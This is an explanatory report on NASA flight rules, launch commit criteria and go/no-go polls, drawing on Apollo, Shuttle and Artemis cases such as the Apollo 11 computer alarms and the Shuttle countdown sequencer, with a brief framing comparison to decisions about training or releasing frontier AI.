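# NASA Flight Rules, Launch Commit Criteria and Go/No-Go Polls, and Their Use for Frontier AI

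## What flight rules, launch commit criteria and go/no-go polls are

Before a crewed flight, NASA decides what it will do about the failures it can foresee. Launch commit criteria are the measured conditions, such as tank pressures, temperatures and winds, that must hold for a countdown to continue to liftoff. Flight rules apply once the rocket is moving. Each rule pairs a fault in a given phase of the flight with the action that controllers will take. In a go/no-go poll, held shortly before the flight enters a new and usually riskier phase, one official asks each person responsible for part of the flight to answer "go" or "no-go". Companies that build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, face a comparable choice whenever they begin a large training run or release a model.

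The launch of Artemis II, which carried four astronauts around the Moon in April 2026, involved both launch commit criteria and polls. According to NASA's *Artemis II Launch Day Updates* (2026), launch director Charlie Blackwell-Thompson gave the "go" to fill the tanks at about 7:30 a.m. on 1 April. At 5 p.m., with the crew aboard, engineers were working on a fault in their link to the flight termination system, which lets people on the ground destroy a rocket that veers off course. The launch was no-go without assurance that this system would work. Because that criterion was already settled, the engineers could concentrate on finding a way to test the link, and about 15 minutes later NASA reported the problem solved. At 6:22 p.m. Blackwell-Thompson polled her team on the last ten minutes of the countdown and got a unanimous "go", and the rocket lifted off at 6:35. The next day the mission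 management team, a panel of senior managers, held another poll on the engine burn of nearly six minutes that would send the crew out of Earth orbit towards the Moon. The result was also "go", according to NASA's *Artemis II Flight Day 2* (2026).

Launch commit criteria give way to flight rules at liftoff. Stopping a countdown delays the launch by hours or days, but a rocket in flight can't wait, and ending the flight is itself dangerous. A flight rule can therefore direct controllers to keep going. NASA's *Apollo Flight Mission Rules* (1969), the rule book for the first Moon landing, directed controllers during launch to prefer continuing into orbit and coming down in the western Atlantic over aborting on the way up. This applied if the crew was well, no fault threatened its safety, and supplies would last for one trip around the Earth plus re-entry.

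The boundary is not exact. The Apollo 11 book also covers the end of the countdown, because controllers in Houston were watching the spacecraft by then and could ask for a stop.

### The vocabulary

The Apollo programme called its flight rules "mission rules", and the Apollo 11 book defines most of the terms in its opening pages. A redline is the maximum or minimum allowed value of a critical measurement. Engineers set it at the level where any further decline in the system could end the primary mission, so crossing it is a warning rather than a failure. The limits in the book were the best estimates of the vehicle's real limits, with no allowance added for slow or inaccurate instruments.

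Apollo also graded equipment and measurements by how much the flight needed them. A mandatory item was essential to the primary mission, including crew safety and effective control from the ground. Every measurement with a redline was mandatory. NASA's *Mission Rules* (1969) for the Lunar Landing Training Vehicle, a jet-and-rocket craft in which astronauts practised the landing, gives nearly the same definitions in a more legible copy. It defines the two lower grades as highly desirable, for items that support the mission but are essential only to its test objectives, and desirable, for items that are not essential. On Apollo 11, controllers would not stop the countdown for a desirable item.

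Several terms describe ways of stopping a launch or flight. A hold interrupts the countdown for bad weather, a repair or another condition unfit for launch. Recycling means stopping the clock and returning it to an earlier point, and scrubbing means postponing the launch. A cutoff is a manual or automatic command that stops the launch sequence after its automatic part has begun. An abort, in the Apollo 11 definition, ends the mission by separating the spacecraft from its rocket before the spacecraft reaches orbit. Controllers also used the word more loosely at the time, for example for breaking off a descent to the Moon. It now covers ending any flight early to save the crew or the vehicle.

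The meaning of these terms changed as liftoff approached. Until one minute before liftoff, a controller who saw a mandatory item fail had to confirm the failure before requesting a hold or a cutoff. In the last minute, the controller requested a cutoff without confirming the failure, because there was no time. At twenty seconds, every mandatory item became highly desirable instead, unless the book marked it as mandatory until liftoff. Nobody was to attempt a manual cutoff between engine ignition and zero. Similarly, on Artemis, any stop after the automated launch sequencer takes over, about half a minute before liftoff, ends the attempt for that day.

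### Who decides

During Apollo, the launch director's team at Kennedy Space Center in Florida ran the countdown, and the flight director's team at mission control in Houston ran the flight. Complete ground control passed to Houston when the rocket rose past the top of the umbilical tower, the structure that connected it to the ground, and a manager at Kennedy called "clear tower" over the voice line. *From Training to Mission Control* (Schultz, 2026) describes the same transfer for Artemis II, to a team in Houston under lead flight director Jeff Radigan.

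For the few seconds between liftoff and that call, the two directors shared responsibility for requesting an abort. The launch operations manager, the only person at Kennedy who could send the request, had a short list of grounds for it: a major structural failure or explosion, downward motion, uncontrollable tilting, or a catastrophic fire before liftoff. Controllers needed two independent signs of trouble before sending the request, which lit a lamp on the commander's panel. The crew also had two cues, the lamp and a spoken "abort".

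The commander could take any action in flight that he judged essential to the crew's safety, and if the radio failed, he took charge of the mission within the rules. The Space Shuttle program kept this division of authority and put it into law. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2011), a Shuttle commander answered to the flight director in Houston in normal flight, but not in an emergency.

On Apollo 11, nine officials could request a hold within their own areas, including the commander, the test conductors for the rocket and the spacecraft, and the Defense Department's manager. Only the mission director, who represented NASA headquarters, could scrub the launch. The rules also gave the mission director more discretion than the people at the consoles. The mission director held the main authority to downgrade a mandatory item, after hearing from the programme managers and the launch and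 flight directors, and could launch without a mandatory item if it could not be restored before the launch window closed.

Each console in mission control covered its own field. Kraft, in *This Is Mission Control*, lists a retrofire officer who kept track of ways to return to Earth, a flight dynamics officer for the trajectory, a guidance officer for the onboard computers and a flight surgeon. The flight director led the team, and an astronaut serving as capsule communicator passed the director's instructions to the crew. Four such teams worked in shifts during every Apollo mission.

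Contractors build most of the hardware and know it best. For Artemis II, SpacePolicyOnline's *Artemis II Ready to Go on April 1, Weather Permitting* (2026) lists Boeing for the rocket, Aerojet Rocketdyne for its main engines, Northrop Grumman for the solid boosters, United Launch Alliance for the upper stage, Lockheed Martin and Airbus for the spacecraft, and Amentum for the ground systems. Contractors' engineers also advise during flights. When an explosion crippled Apollo 13 on its way to the Moon, ten telephone lines connected mission control with experts at Grumman, which had built the lunar module. How much weight a contractor's "no" carries became the central issue in the decision to launch the Shuttle Challenger in January 1986.

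### Why NASA decides in advance

NASA's Apollo 11 flight rules book describes the rules as "preplanned decisions designed to minimize the amount of real-time rationalization" when something abnormal happens. The book for the landing trainer uses almost the same sentence. Neither defines "rationalization". An engineer in 1969 probably meant working out the reasons for a decision, but the word also means finding excuses for what one already wants to do, and deciding in advance helps limit both.

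The most obvious reason is that controllers may have little time to decide. About five minutes into the first descent to the Moon, the lunar module's computer began to raise alarms. Kraft, who was responsible for that computer's software, recalls that Steve Bales, the 27-year-old controller in charge of the problem, had to decide immediately whether to continue or abort. Bales answered with the "loudest and most emphatic" "go" Kraft had ever heard.

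The same moment shows the pressure to continue. Kraft remembers thinking, "Had we come all this way for naught?" That is a natural thought, but a poor basis for judging a computer alarm. People who choose a limit months earlier, with no crew in orbit around the Moon and no launch window about to close, have less reason to bend it in favour of continuing. The trainer's rules applied this idea strictly on a small scale. Nobody could add a manoeuvre to the flight plan in real time, the craft did not fly in winds above 15 miles per hour, and the pilot landed if any system failed in the air.

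The third reason is that authority was divided. Managers in Washington, launch crews in Florida, controllers in Houston, contractors in several states and three people in a spacecraft could not negotiate while a fault developed. Apollo's mission rules were agreements among these groups, and NASA distributed them to everyone with an operational role. The groups could therefore meet before a flight to argue about how much risk to accept, with time for the losing side to be heard.

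This evidence doesn't prove that written rules made Apollo safer, because the sentence about rationalization is a statement of intent and Kraft's chapter is a memoir by the man who approved the Apollo 11 rules. Kraft writes that planning for every "what if" could reduce reliability if it added confusion or complexity, and he calls this "quite often a fine line to walk". Rules also help only with failures that somebody has imagined. In January 1967, a fire during a ground test killed three astronauts in their spacecraft on the pad. Kraft, who was at his console in Houston that day, writes that his team "thought we had considered every eventuality".

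### From Kraft's notebooks to Artemis

Christopher Kraft started the rule books. He was flight director for every flight of Mercury, America's first crewed space programme, and he directed the design of mission control in Houston, according to the biographical notes in Logsdon (1999), *Managing the Moon Program*. *Conductor in a Command Post*, a Time profile from the years of the two-man Gemini flights, traces the rules to blue notebooks that Kraft had kept since the Mercury flights began in 1959. He told the magazine that the early controllers were nervous because "we didn't know how to fly and we didn't know enough rules". They did know that missiles sometimes went out of control after leaving the pad.

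The rule books grew as NASA flew more missions. In the Mercury years, the mission rules and the pilot's procedures together fitted into a handbook of ten to twelve pages, much like one for a military aircraft. After nine crewed flights, the rules alone ran to 300 pages and 882 entries, with a copy at every console. They covered the loss of voice contact, falling cabin pressure and a hurricane over the landing area. Each flight gave reasons to change the rules, and controllers rehearsed their responses in simulations. By April 1969, the Apollo 11 book had 31 numbered sections, covering topics such as the launch vehicle, the crew's health and the experiments they would leave on the Moon.

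Because the Shuttle flew often, NASA wrote one standing set of rules for all its flights and added a shorter annex for each mission. Once the Shuttle began to visit the International Space Station, the standing rules filled several volumes. NASA's *Joint Shuttle-ISS Operational Flight Rules Annex* (2007) lists Volume A for the Shuttle, Volume B for the station, Volume C for the two together, and Volume D for the station with the Russian Soyuz and Progress craft. The Shuttle retired in 2011, but the station's rules remain in force, and the Code of Federal Regulations subjects every crew member to them, regardless of which partner agency sent them.

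Artemis has its own flight rules and launch commit criteria. Rick LaBrode, lead flight director for the uncrewed Artemis I mission of 2022, lists developing the flight rules as one of his duties in Natural Inquirer's *Rick LaBrode, Lead Flight Director for the Flight Control Team*. NASASpaceflight's *EGS Integration Console engineers review Artemis I campaign* (2023) describes software at Kennedy that checks hundreds of measurements against the launch commit criteria at the same time and flags any that fall outside them.

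The weather limits are the easiest of these criteria for an outsider to understand. NASA's *Artemis II Weather Criteria* rule out a launch if the temperature at two heights on the pad stays above 94.5 degrees Fahrenheit for thirty minutes. The lower limit ranges from 38 to 49 degrees, depending on wind and humidity. Rain on the flight path also rules out a launch. If lightning strikes within ten nautical miles of the flight path, the launch team must wait thirty minutes unless the clouds and the electric field near the ground meet further conditions. If forecasters see a hazard the list does not cover, they report it to the launch director, who decides whether it would endanger the flight.

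## How a flight rule is written, tested and used in flight

*Apollo Experience Report* (Keyser, 1974) follows the Apollo flight rules from the first guidelines, about two years before a new programme's first launch, to the last rewriting before liftoff. Larry Keyser is listed at the front of the 1969 Apollo 11 rules book as the person in Houston to whom other organisations sent their comments.

### From guideline to rule

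Apollo rules came in three layers. NASA headquarters supplied general rules on how to prepare, coordinate and review all the others. The director of flight operations in Houston and his flight directors then wrote guidelines for each mission. Within those guidelines, each flight controller wrote specific rules for his own field, such as electrical power or communications. The team relied on these specific rules when something broke.

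Work on flight rules began while engineers could still change the design. Planners examined how failures on board or on the ground would affect the mission, and used this to set limits that the flight should not exceed. They first tried to design the mission to stay within each limit, and wrote a rule where that failed. Sometimes they could not find a workable rule either, and NASA had to change the flight profile or how the crew would operate a system. Writing rules therefore also helped planners find faults in the plan while there was time to fix them.

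Eugene Kranz, the flight director on duty during the first Moon landing, describes a similar benefit for hardware in *Flight Control in the Apollo Program*, written with Covington. His controllers turned the manufacturers' engineering drawings into one-page schematics for their own handbook, which gave them a chance to spot weaknesses in the design.

About six months before a flight, NASA assigned its detailed objectives and the controllers began writing the specific rules. They drew on flight and ground tests, engineering simulations, design specifications and experience from training. They put crew safety first, then weighed the mission's objectives against the reliability of the equipment and the risks of continuing. Meanwhile, other people wrote the crew's checklists and the ground team's procedures. The rules, checklists and procedures had to agree, because the crew needed steps for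 carrying out each ruling.

The rules also determined which measurements were mandatory. NASA's *Apollo 11 Final Flight Mission Rules* (1969) made a measurement on the spacecraft or rocket mandatory if crew safety required it, or if controllers needed it to apply a rule on aborting, ending the mission early or entering the next phase. The lists of mandatory measurements gave the number of the rule that depended on each one, which made it harder to call a measurement mandatory without identifying the decision it was needed for.

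A specific rule had four columns: the condition or malfunction, the phase of flight, the ruling, and a space for cues, notes and comments. According to Kranz and Covington, the format had stayed the same since Mercury, and other documents recorded the reasoning and trade-offs behind each rule. If a specific rule differed from a general guideline, the specific rule applied.

For some failures, NASA let controllers look up the decision in a table. The Apollo 11 book has a table for each of five launch directions, covering tracking stations that failed before launch. A controller found the row for the failed stations, read across to the column for the capability they had lost, such as telemetry or voice, and found "go" or "no-go".

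### Simulation as the test of a rule

About ninety days before liftoff, the controllers and the crew began testing the rules in simulations. The whole control team sat at its consoles and received artificial data, as if a flight were under way. For about 30 percent of the simulation time, according to Kranz and Covington, the data came from mathematical models of the spacecraft and rocket. For the rest, the astronauts took part from spacecraft simulators, and simulation staff introduced failures to test the rules and procedures.

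These exercises showed that some rules were wrong and others were missing. Keyser reports that they also frequently exposed rules that were sensible but impossible to carry out, because the controllers had too little time or inadequate data. People reviewing a rule around a table could easily miss this problem. The team would rewrite the rule to allow for the delay, change the procedures to match, and run the exercise again. This cycle, which gave the rules "their finest critique", continued until liftoff.

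NASA kept revising the Apollo 11 rules in the three months before launch. The 16 April edition of *Apollo 11 Flight Mission Rules* (NASA, 1969) opens with a notice that the rules would undergo "an extensive evaluation" in simulations and that revisions would follow on coloured pages. A "final" edition appeared on 16 May, but Revision A followed on 20 June. Revision B replaced more than sixty pages on 3 July, thirteen days before launch.

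Even then, the book contained limits that the responsible office had not yet confirmed, which NASA underlined. In the rule for rejecting the lunar module's backup guidance system during ascent from the Moon, all three limits were still "TBD" (to be determined).

Late changes needed more approval than early ones. After the first of two major prelaunch tests, the mission director had to approve any change that affected safety, the test objectives or the conditions for launch. He could do so verbally if time was short.

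### The rule on lost telemetry

Keyser's worked example is the Apollo 11 rule on losing telemetry, the measurements a spacecraft radios to the ground. Planners had drawn up a timeline of which way the lunar module would point. It showed that ground stations would lose telemetry and tracking while the craft was between 50,000 and 20,000 feet up if the landing site was more than 20 degrees of longitude from the centre of the Moon's near side.

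The lunar module's contractors proposed several changes to hardware, software and procedures. One was to turn the craft during that stretch to point its antenna better. The spacecraft programme office rejected any change to the design because of weight, schedule and cost. The astronauts agreed with the office and considered voice contact alone safe enough between those heights. They also formally opposed a rule that would force them to hold a particular attitude, at least until simulations had shown it was workable. The flight controllers, however, considered all communications mandatory and wanted the attitude constraint in the plan.

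The preliminary rule followed the controllers' position that the descent could neither begin nor continue without telemetry and tracking. After everyone involved discussed how various lunar module failures would play out if no data reached the ground, the astronauts agreed to turn the craft if necessary. After realistic simulations of the descent and ascent, the team decided that constant telemetry was not essential, but that people on the ground needed adequate data for each decision to continue.

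The final rule has separate rulings for losing the low-rate data, the high-rate data and all telemetry. In the last case it reads, in plain words:

| Condition | Phase | Ruling | Notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of all lunar module telemetry | Docked to the command module | Continue the mission | The ground network reports that the data signal is gone; see the malfunction procedure for communications |
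| | Powered descent, from ignition to about 500 feet | Abort and dock as soon as practicable | |
| | Powered descent, from about 500 feet to touchdown | Continue | |
| | On the Moon | Lift off at the next opportunity | |

This looks stricter than the compromise Keyser describes, but the two are compatible if "loss" meant a failed link rather than a temporary gap. The controllers treated it that way on Apollo 11. When data dropped out shortly before the descent, Kranz asked his team to make their go/no-go decisions on the last data they had received.

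The same fault led to opposite rulings above and below 500 feet because the dangers of aborting and of landing changed on the way down. Kranz and Covington explain the general guideline for the descent. During the first five minutes, the lunar module could return to orbit on its descent engine alone, so the crew could keep the descent stage, with its oxygen, water and batteries, in case the rendezvous took a long time. Later, too little descent propellant remained for that, and it was better to land, spend the two hours of one command module orbit working out what was wrong, and then make a normal ascent, which the crew and controllers had practised more than any emergency.

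Under the telemetry rule, the change came much lower, at "low gate", where the crew took over and flew by hand. Between the five-minute mark and low gate, a specific instruction to abort therefore took precedence over the general preference for landing. The landing radar rule worked the same way, requiring the crew to abort if the radar had supplied no data by 10,000 feet.

The likely reason for the telemetry rule is that the ground still had decisions to make in that stretch and needed data for them. Below low gate, the crew was flying the landing itself, and NASA recognised no trajectory or guidance limit as grounds for an abort. However, a crew that landed without telemetry was to leave at the first chance.

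### What the Shuttle added

The Shuttle had standing volumes of rules and a separate annex for each flight, and the two could conflict. The first rule in the annex for STS-115, which took solar arrays to the International Space Station in September 2006, gave the annex precedence as "a one flight/one sub-increment waiver to the generic books". A sub-increment is part of one crew's stay on the station. The exception therefore ended with the flight, and the standing rule applied again unless someone changed it.

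The Shuttle books also printed explanations under many rules, with the rule in capitals and the explanation in ordinary type. Some explanations are trivial, such as one on which equipment used which laptop sockets. They are more valuable for safety limits, because they help a controller judge whether a limit still makes sense in a case the writers did not foresee.

NASA marked each altered passage with the number of the change request behind it and put a reminder on every page to check that it is the correct version. Between 11 May and 31 July 2006, NASA changed more than a hundred rules in this annex. The approval page has spaces for the lead flight directors and managers of the Shuttle and the station, for officials of the Russian company Energia and for the manager of Canada's station programme. The annex includes rules on inspecting the heat shield in orbit, which followed from the loss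 of Columbia in 2003.

By 2006, the Apollo sequence of writing, consulting and simulating had become part of a flight director's standard preparation. NASA's *Flight Director Console Handbook* from that year has one planning template for orbit and another for ascent and entry. Both include flight-specific rules, along with meetings with the crew, the individual controllers and the simulation supervisor. The handbook also has a checklist for a "Tiger Team", an extra group of specialists for problems that the regular shifts cannot handle alone.

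### From an abnormal reading to a decision

In flight, the crew or mission control first had to recognise that a condition was abnormal, then judge how urgent it was. If the failure was catastrophic and left no time, Keyser writes, an immediate abort was required. Otherwise the team tried to isolate the source. The astronauts worked through their malfunction procedures while controllers watched the results, replayed telemetry and voice recordings, looked for trends and compared the readings with earlier tests and flights.

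A bad reading may come from a faulty sensor, so the Apollo 11 rules also covered which instrument to trust. If the cockpit and the ground showed different values, the cockpit reading took precedence, as long as the cockpit instruments were adequate and working. If the lunar module's two guidance systems disagreed after the engine burn that lowered its orbit, the crew used the rendezvous radar to decide which was right.

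Once the team had found the source of a fault, it considered what the fault might lead to. If the fault threatened a catastrophe, controllers and crew tried to prevent one by operating the system differently, and ended the flight if the danger remained. If no catastrophe threatened, the decision to continue depended partly on how many of the mission's objectives remained. The team consulted the rules, the flight plan and any prepared alternate missions, and chose a course that put crew safety first.

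When no rule fitted, controllers reasoned from the principles they had used to write the rules. Keyser considers this less desirable because there was little or no time to review, simulate and rewrite a ruling made in flight. The flight director could also take any action necessary for a successful mission, which also matters when people want to depart from a rule.

Written instructions can also go out of date during a flight. A checklist for a healthy spacecraft may be wrong once a pump has failed or the schedule has changed. In *Using Phase Space Attractors to Evaluate System Safety Constraint Enforcement*, Owens (2009) studied how Shuttle mission control revised its procedures after changes in the vehicle or its environment invalidated them. He calibrated his simulation models with data from five Shuttle missions, so real flights required this work.

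### The 80 percent estimate

Keyser estimates that NASA had analysed about 80 percent of all problems in Apollo flights, large and small, and documented a course of action for them beforehand. In most of these cases, choosing the best response was "essentially automatic". The team "readily" solved the remaining 20 percent with the same logic. Kranz and Covington give the same figure in almost the same words, and add that the team had simulated the problems in the 80 percent.

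Neither work counts or lists the problems, or defines what qualified as one. The wording is so similar that one estimate probably comes from the other. Kranz and Covington seem to have written first, since *Flexible Yet Disciplined Mission Planning*, a chapter by Kraft, Mayer and colleagues in the same NASA volume, has a table of Apollo flights that ends with Apollo 12 in November 1969. If the estimate dates from around then, Keyser repeated it after five more flights, including Apollo 13, whose oxygen tank exploded, with no sign of a recount. The estimate is a rule of thumb from experienced insiders, and quoting it as a measurement would be misleading.

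The percentage is also hard to interpret because it covers problems "large and small". A failed gauge and an explosion each count as one problem, so the percentage could be high even if there was no plan for the worst day of the programme. Planners also deliberately covered some contingencies in more detail than others, since Kraft and colleagues call it "virtually impossible" to plan for every one. They made specific plans for all potential aborts that involved crew safety, but prepared most alternate missions only by class. For the rest, they had computer programs for working out a new mission during the flight. They therefore probably foresaw a larger share of the threats to the crew than of the threats to the mission's objectives.

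The estimate also does not show that written rules made the flights safer. Keyser infers "prompt and accurate preplanned action" from the fact that problems had a documented response, but gives no figures on how often the response was right or how quickly controllers applied it. There were no Apollo flights without written rules for comparison. Controllers might have done nearly as well if they had studied the same failures in the same detail without agreeing on a ruling.

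Apollo had few flights, and several of them attempted something for the first time. Even so, the people involved believed they had foreseen about four in five of the problems that occurred, in enough detail to write down what to do.

### Apollo 11: a gap found in rehearsal

Revision B of the Apollo 11 rules lists nine trajectory and guidance conditions for ending the powered descent. They include guidance errors beyond set limits, the wrong engine thrust and a landing site that the crew could not see in time. The list does not include an alarm from the lunar module's computer.

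Controllers found the gap in one of the last rehearsals, about two weeks before the landing, when the simulation staff triggered a computer alarm during a practice descent. Steve Bales, the guidance officer, had no ruling for it and called for an abort, and Kranz agreed. Kranz later said that the simulation supervisor, Dick Koos, told them they should have landed. The computer had still been guiding the craft, and they had aborted on one cue when their own rules called for two. Bales and his colleagues then went through the possible alarms and decided which required an abort. Jack Garman, a young engineer who supported Bales from a back room, kept a handwritten list.

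On 20 July the real computer raised alarm 1202, which meant that it had more work than it could finish in time. As designed, the software restarted, dropped the less important jobs and kept the guidance running. Garman recognised the code, and Bales gave his emphatic "go". Several more alarms followed, one of them the closely related 1201. Each time, the landing could continue as long as the alarm was not continuous and the guidance remained good. The first alarm also came close to the point where the general guideline began to favour landing.

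Bales had already made the same decision wrongly in a simulation. The team had a prepared response to the alarm by the time of the flight, but not at the start of the month. Reviewers had missed the alarm through four editions of the rules, and the team found it because the simulation staff happened to choose that fault. This is good evidence for rehearsing with people whose job is to cause trouble. But if the staff had chosen a different fault that day, Bales could have faced the alarm for the first time above the Moon.

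### Apollo 12: a failure without a ready-made answer

Four months later, lightning struck Apollo 12 during launch. According to Kranz and Covington, the strike came 36.5 seconds after liftoff and disconnected all three fuel cells, the spacecraft's main source of electricity. Two of the three batteries normally used for re-entry had to carry the main loads. As the voltage fell to about 22 volts, the equipment that prepared most electrical measurements for transmission shut down, as designed.

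Controllers lost telemetry at the same moment. They first thought the rocket's exhaust was blocking the signal, but gave up that theory when the crew reported warning lights. At 52 seconds the crew reported that it had also lost the platform, the spacecraft's reference for guidance. Telemetry returned at 60 seconds, with little usable information about the electrical system.

John Aaron, the controller for the electrical and environmental systems, asked the crew to switch to the secondary signal conditioning equipment. When they did so at 98 seconds, data returned to his display, and he saw that the three fuel cells were disconnected. He asked the crew to reset them. The crew reconnected two at 144 seconds and the third at 171. The voltage rose to about 30 volts, and the electrical readings returned to normal.

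Kranz and Covington credit planning, training and well-designed displays, and mention no rule for this combination of failures. Rules probably helped indirectly. In the Apollo 11 rule book, NASA had already decided that neither the loss of all telemetry from the command module nor any communications failure was a reason to end a launch. If the same rules applied to Apollo 12, a blank screen alone was not a reason to abort, and Aaron had time to find out what was wrong. The Saturn rocket, which had its own guidance, flew normally throughout.

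Aaron's first request restored the measurements without repairing anything in the electrical system, and he acted on the fuel cells only after that. This follows the order in Keyser's account, in which the team isolates a problem before choosing a response. Aaron later said he recognised the strange pattern of readings from a ground test about a year earlier. He found the answer through his knowledge of the equipment, which no rule could have replaced.

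After the strike, the crew and mission control had to determine whether the spacecraft was still fit to go to the Moon. The flight plan had the crew orbit Earth before the engine burn that would commit them to the journey, so they could check the systems with mission control first. The spacecraft was in good order, and the crew went on to make the second lunar landing. The strike led NASA to tighten its lightning criteria for launch.

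### Flight 51-F: when the sensor is at fault

The Shuttle had only one abort during ascent, according to *SSME Pursuit Improvement*, a review of the Space Shuttle main engine. This was on flight 51-F, on 29 July 1985. Each engine had two sensors that measured the temperature of the gas leaving the turbine of its high-pressure fuel pump. If the readings went above a redline, the engine's controller automatically shut the engine down, because a turbopump that breaks up can destroy an engine faster than anyone can react.

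On Challenger's centre engine, one of these sensors failed about three and a half minutes after liftoff. The other failed a little over two minutes later, giving a falsely high reading that led the controller to shut down a healthy engine. Mission control called for an "abort to orbit", the mildest of the Shuttle's abort modes, in which the crew continued on the remaining engines to a lower orbit than planned.

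About eight minutes into the flight, a sensor of the same type failed on the right engine, and the paired sensor began to read close to the redline. Jenny Howard, the booster systems engineer in mission control, recommended that the crew inhibit the automatic limits. They did, and the engine kept running. A second shutdown could have forced a far more dangerous abort, and perhaps killed the crew and destroyed the vehicle. Challenger reached orbit and stayed there for nearly eight days.

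The limit was reasonable and the automatic system applied it correctly, but the measurement was false. Having two sensors did not solve the problem, because sensors of the same design in the same hot gas can fail for the same reason. Apollo's two signs of trouble, by contrast, had to be independent.

With the limits inhibited as Howard recommended, the engine would not have shut down automatically if it had really overheated. She had to judge within seconds whether a false reading was more likely than a failing pump, and the two bad sensors on the centre engine were strong evidence that it was.

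The possibility had been at least partly foreseen, because the cockpit had a switch to inhibit the limits. The Shuttle's booster controllers also eventually had written procedures for losing an engine with the limits enabled, for exceeding the limits while they were inhibited, and for a "suspect engine".

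## How launch commit criteria stop a countdown

A bad sensor like those on flight 51-F usually delays a launch by a day or two if it is found on the pad, but in flight it can cause an engine to shut down. NASA therefore made countdowns easy to stop. In the last nine minutes before a Shuttle launch, a computer compared measurements with their limits, and several people could stop the clock by hand.

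### The last nine minutes

The Shuttle's clock paused for a planned hold at T-9 minutes, nine minutes of countdown time before liftoff. When the clock restarted, a program called the ground launch sequencer took over. According to NASA's *Ground Launch Sequencer Description Documentation*, the sequencer needed no action from its operator once running, except to deal with failures, unplanned holds and contingencies. It sent commands at set times, checked measurements, and stopped the count if a measurement was outside its limits.

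The count could stop and wait at seven points, which NASA's *Launch Commit Criteria and Background* lists with the step that followed each one:

| Countdown time | Next step |
|---|---|
| T-9 minutes | Start the sequencer |
| T-7 minutes 30 seconds | Swing back the arm the crew used to board |
| T-5 minutes | Start the auxiliary power units, which drove the hydraulics |
| T-4 minutes | Begin the fourth purge sequence |
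| T-2 minutes 55 seconds | Pressurise the liquid oxygen tank |
| T-1 minute 57 seconds | Pressurise the liquid hydrogen tank |
| T-31 seconds | Start the automatic sequence in the Shuttle's own computers |

Each criterion applied for a set part of the count. Some expired at T-9 minutes, and others at T-5 minutes, T-31 seconds or T-10 seconds. When a measurement failed, the sequencer usually kept going until the next point where it could safely wait. A criterion that applied until T-31 seconds could therefore stop the clock at T-5 minutes if it failed at T-8 minutes, which gave engineers more time to find the cause. Where several sensors measured the same thing, the program could require all, any one or a set number of them to pass.

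While the sequencer was monitoring a criterion, the engineers responsible for that system could not change the measurement's alert settings from their own console, so they could not quietly widen the limit. They could still argue that a reading was wrong.

People could also stop the count. Anyone on the launch team who wanted a hold asked the NASA test director, who managed the clock. Anyone who wanted a cutoff asked the sequencer's operator, who had a switch for it. The test director, the integration console and range safety also had hold switches.

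After T-31 seconds, the countdown could not be paused. The Shuttle's own computers were running a sequence that led to engine start within half a minute. If someone pressed a hold switch, the sequencer treated it as a cutoff. It dropped its normal program and ran a series of steps to make the vehicle safe, and the count then had to go back to T-20 minutes or earlier.

On 20 July 1999, the launch team stopped Columbia's countdown at about T-7 seconds, less than half a second before the main engines would have started. An engineer had seen a hydrogen reading of 640 parts per million in the engine compartment, above the limit of 600. NASA concluded that the reading was false. Weather forced another scrub before Columbia launched on 23 July.

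The shuttle's onboard computers could stop a launch even after the main engines had lit. On 12 July 1985, they shut down all three of Challenger's main engines at T-3 seconds because a coolant valve had malfunctioned. The flight, 51-F, launched seventeen days later. A launch became irreversible when the solid boosters ignited at zero, because nobody could turn them off.

### The range safety officer

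Range safety protects people on the ground and does not report to the launch director. The Air Force ran it at Cape Canaveral during the Shuttle years, and the Space Force runs it now. Range safety officers control the flight termination system and can also stop the count before liftoff. During Shuttle countdowns, the sequencer continuously checked their "okay to launch" signals, and their hold switch worked until T-10 seconds.

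Some launch commit criteria were meant to protect people on the ground if the rocket exploded. A layer of warm air above Cape Canaveral can focus the sound of an explosion enough to break windows miles away, so range safety staff used balloon measurements to simulate the blast from an accident. Under the 1988 rules in the National Academies' *Proposed Weather Factors Governing Launch Commit Criteria and Flight Rules*, a risk above one fatality per 100,000 meant a hold or scrub. Between one per 100,000 and one per million, the range commander had to evaluate the case. The rules left some room for judgement, but set its limits in advance and specified who would exercise it.

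NASA's *Space Shuttle Weather Launch Commit Criteria* also required that range safety be able to see the Shuttle directly up to 8,000 feet, although a cloud ceiling of 6,000 feet was acceptable for a short launch window if all the range's instruments worked.

This power still matters. Artemis I, the first flight of NASA's new Moon rocket, was close to a "no-go" in November 2022 because of a problem in testing its flight termination system. *USSF Was Almost 'No Go' for Artemis Moon Launch* (Miller, 2022) reports that the range had to replace a faulty switch before the launch could proceed. The fault that held up Artemis II on launch day in 2026 involved the same kind of system.

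### What a criterion contains

The Shuttle's *Launch Commit Criteria and Background* gives each criterion its own entry. An early entry in the chapter on ground equipment covers the nitrogen that NASA blew through the Shuttle's aft compartment during fuelling, so that any leaking hydrogen would not have enough oxygen to burn.

The entry sets limits on two pressure readings, measured in inches of water, a unit for low pressures. The reading in the supply duct had to stay between 66 and 98 and was normally about 88. The reading where the duct met the Shuttle had to stay between 44 and 86 and was normally about 69. The criterion applied from the start of fuelling, six hours before liftoff on the countdown clock, until T-31 seconds.

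The book explains the basis for these limits below the numbers. Engineers calculated the minimum pressures from the flow the compartment needed, about 75 pounds of nitrogen a minute, assuming the worst leak. The upper limit at the Shuttle was based on the ducts' certified pressure plus the pressure lost along the line. The upper limit in the duct was the pressure at which a blockage could leave the compartment with too little nitrogen.

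The entry also helps engineers diagnose a bad reading. Two low readings suggest a leak or a failed supply, and two high ones suggest a blockage in or beyond the connection to the Shuttle. If the duct reading is high and the other is low, the blockage lies between the sensors. Engineers chose the limits so that a real fault would push the duct reading out of range first. If only the other reading was out of range, they therefore had reason to suspect its sensor.

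The entry ends with the consequences of crossing the limit. Gas could build up, and the instruments that checked for hydrogen and oxygen would no longer give meaningful readings. Someone looking only at a pressure gauge could easily miss that losing the nitrogen would also have weakened this other safeguard.

### The Shuttle's weather limits

The weather criteria are broader because they protect the whole vehicle. These are the main ones from the last years of the programme, as the weather chapter of *Launch Commit Criteria and Background* and NASA's public summary give them:

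| Condition | Limit for launch |
|---|---|
| Heat | No more than 30 minutes above 99°F |
| Cold | No more than 30 minutes below a minimum of 36 to 48°F, depending on wind and humidity |
| Wind at the pad | Peak of 19 to 34 knots, depending on direction |
| Rain | None in the flight path |
| Lightning | Wait 30 minutes after a flash within 10 nautical miles of the flight path, with narrow exceptions |
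| Electric field at the ground | Wait 15 minutes after a reading of 1,500 volts per metre within 5 nautical miles, or 1,000 unless nearby clouds are transparent or low and warm |
| Thick cloud | No flight through a layer at least 4,500 feet thick if any part on the flight path is between 0 and -20°C |

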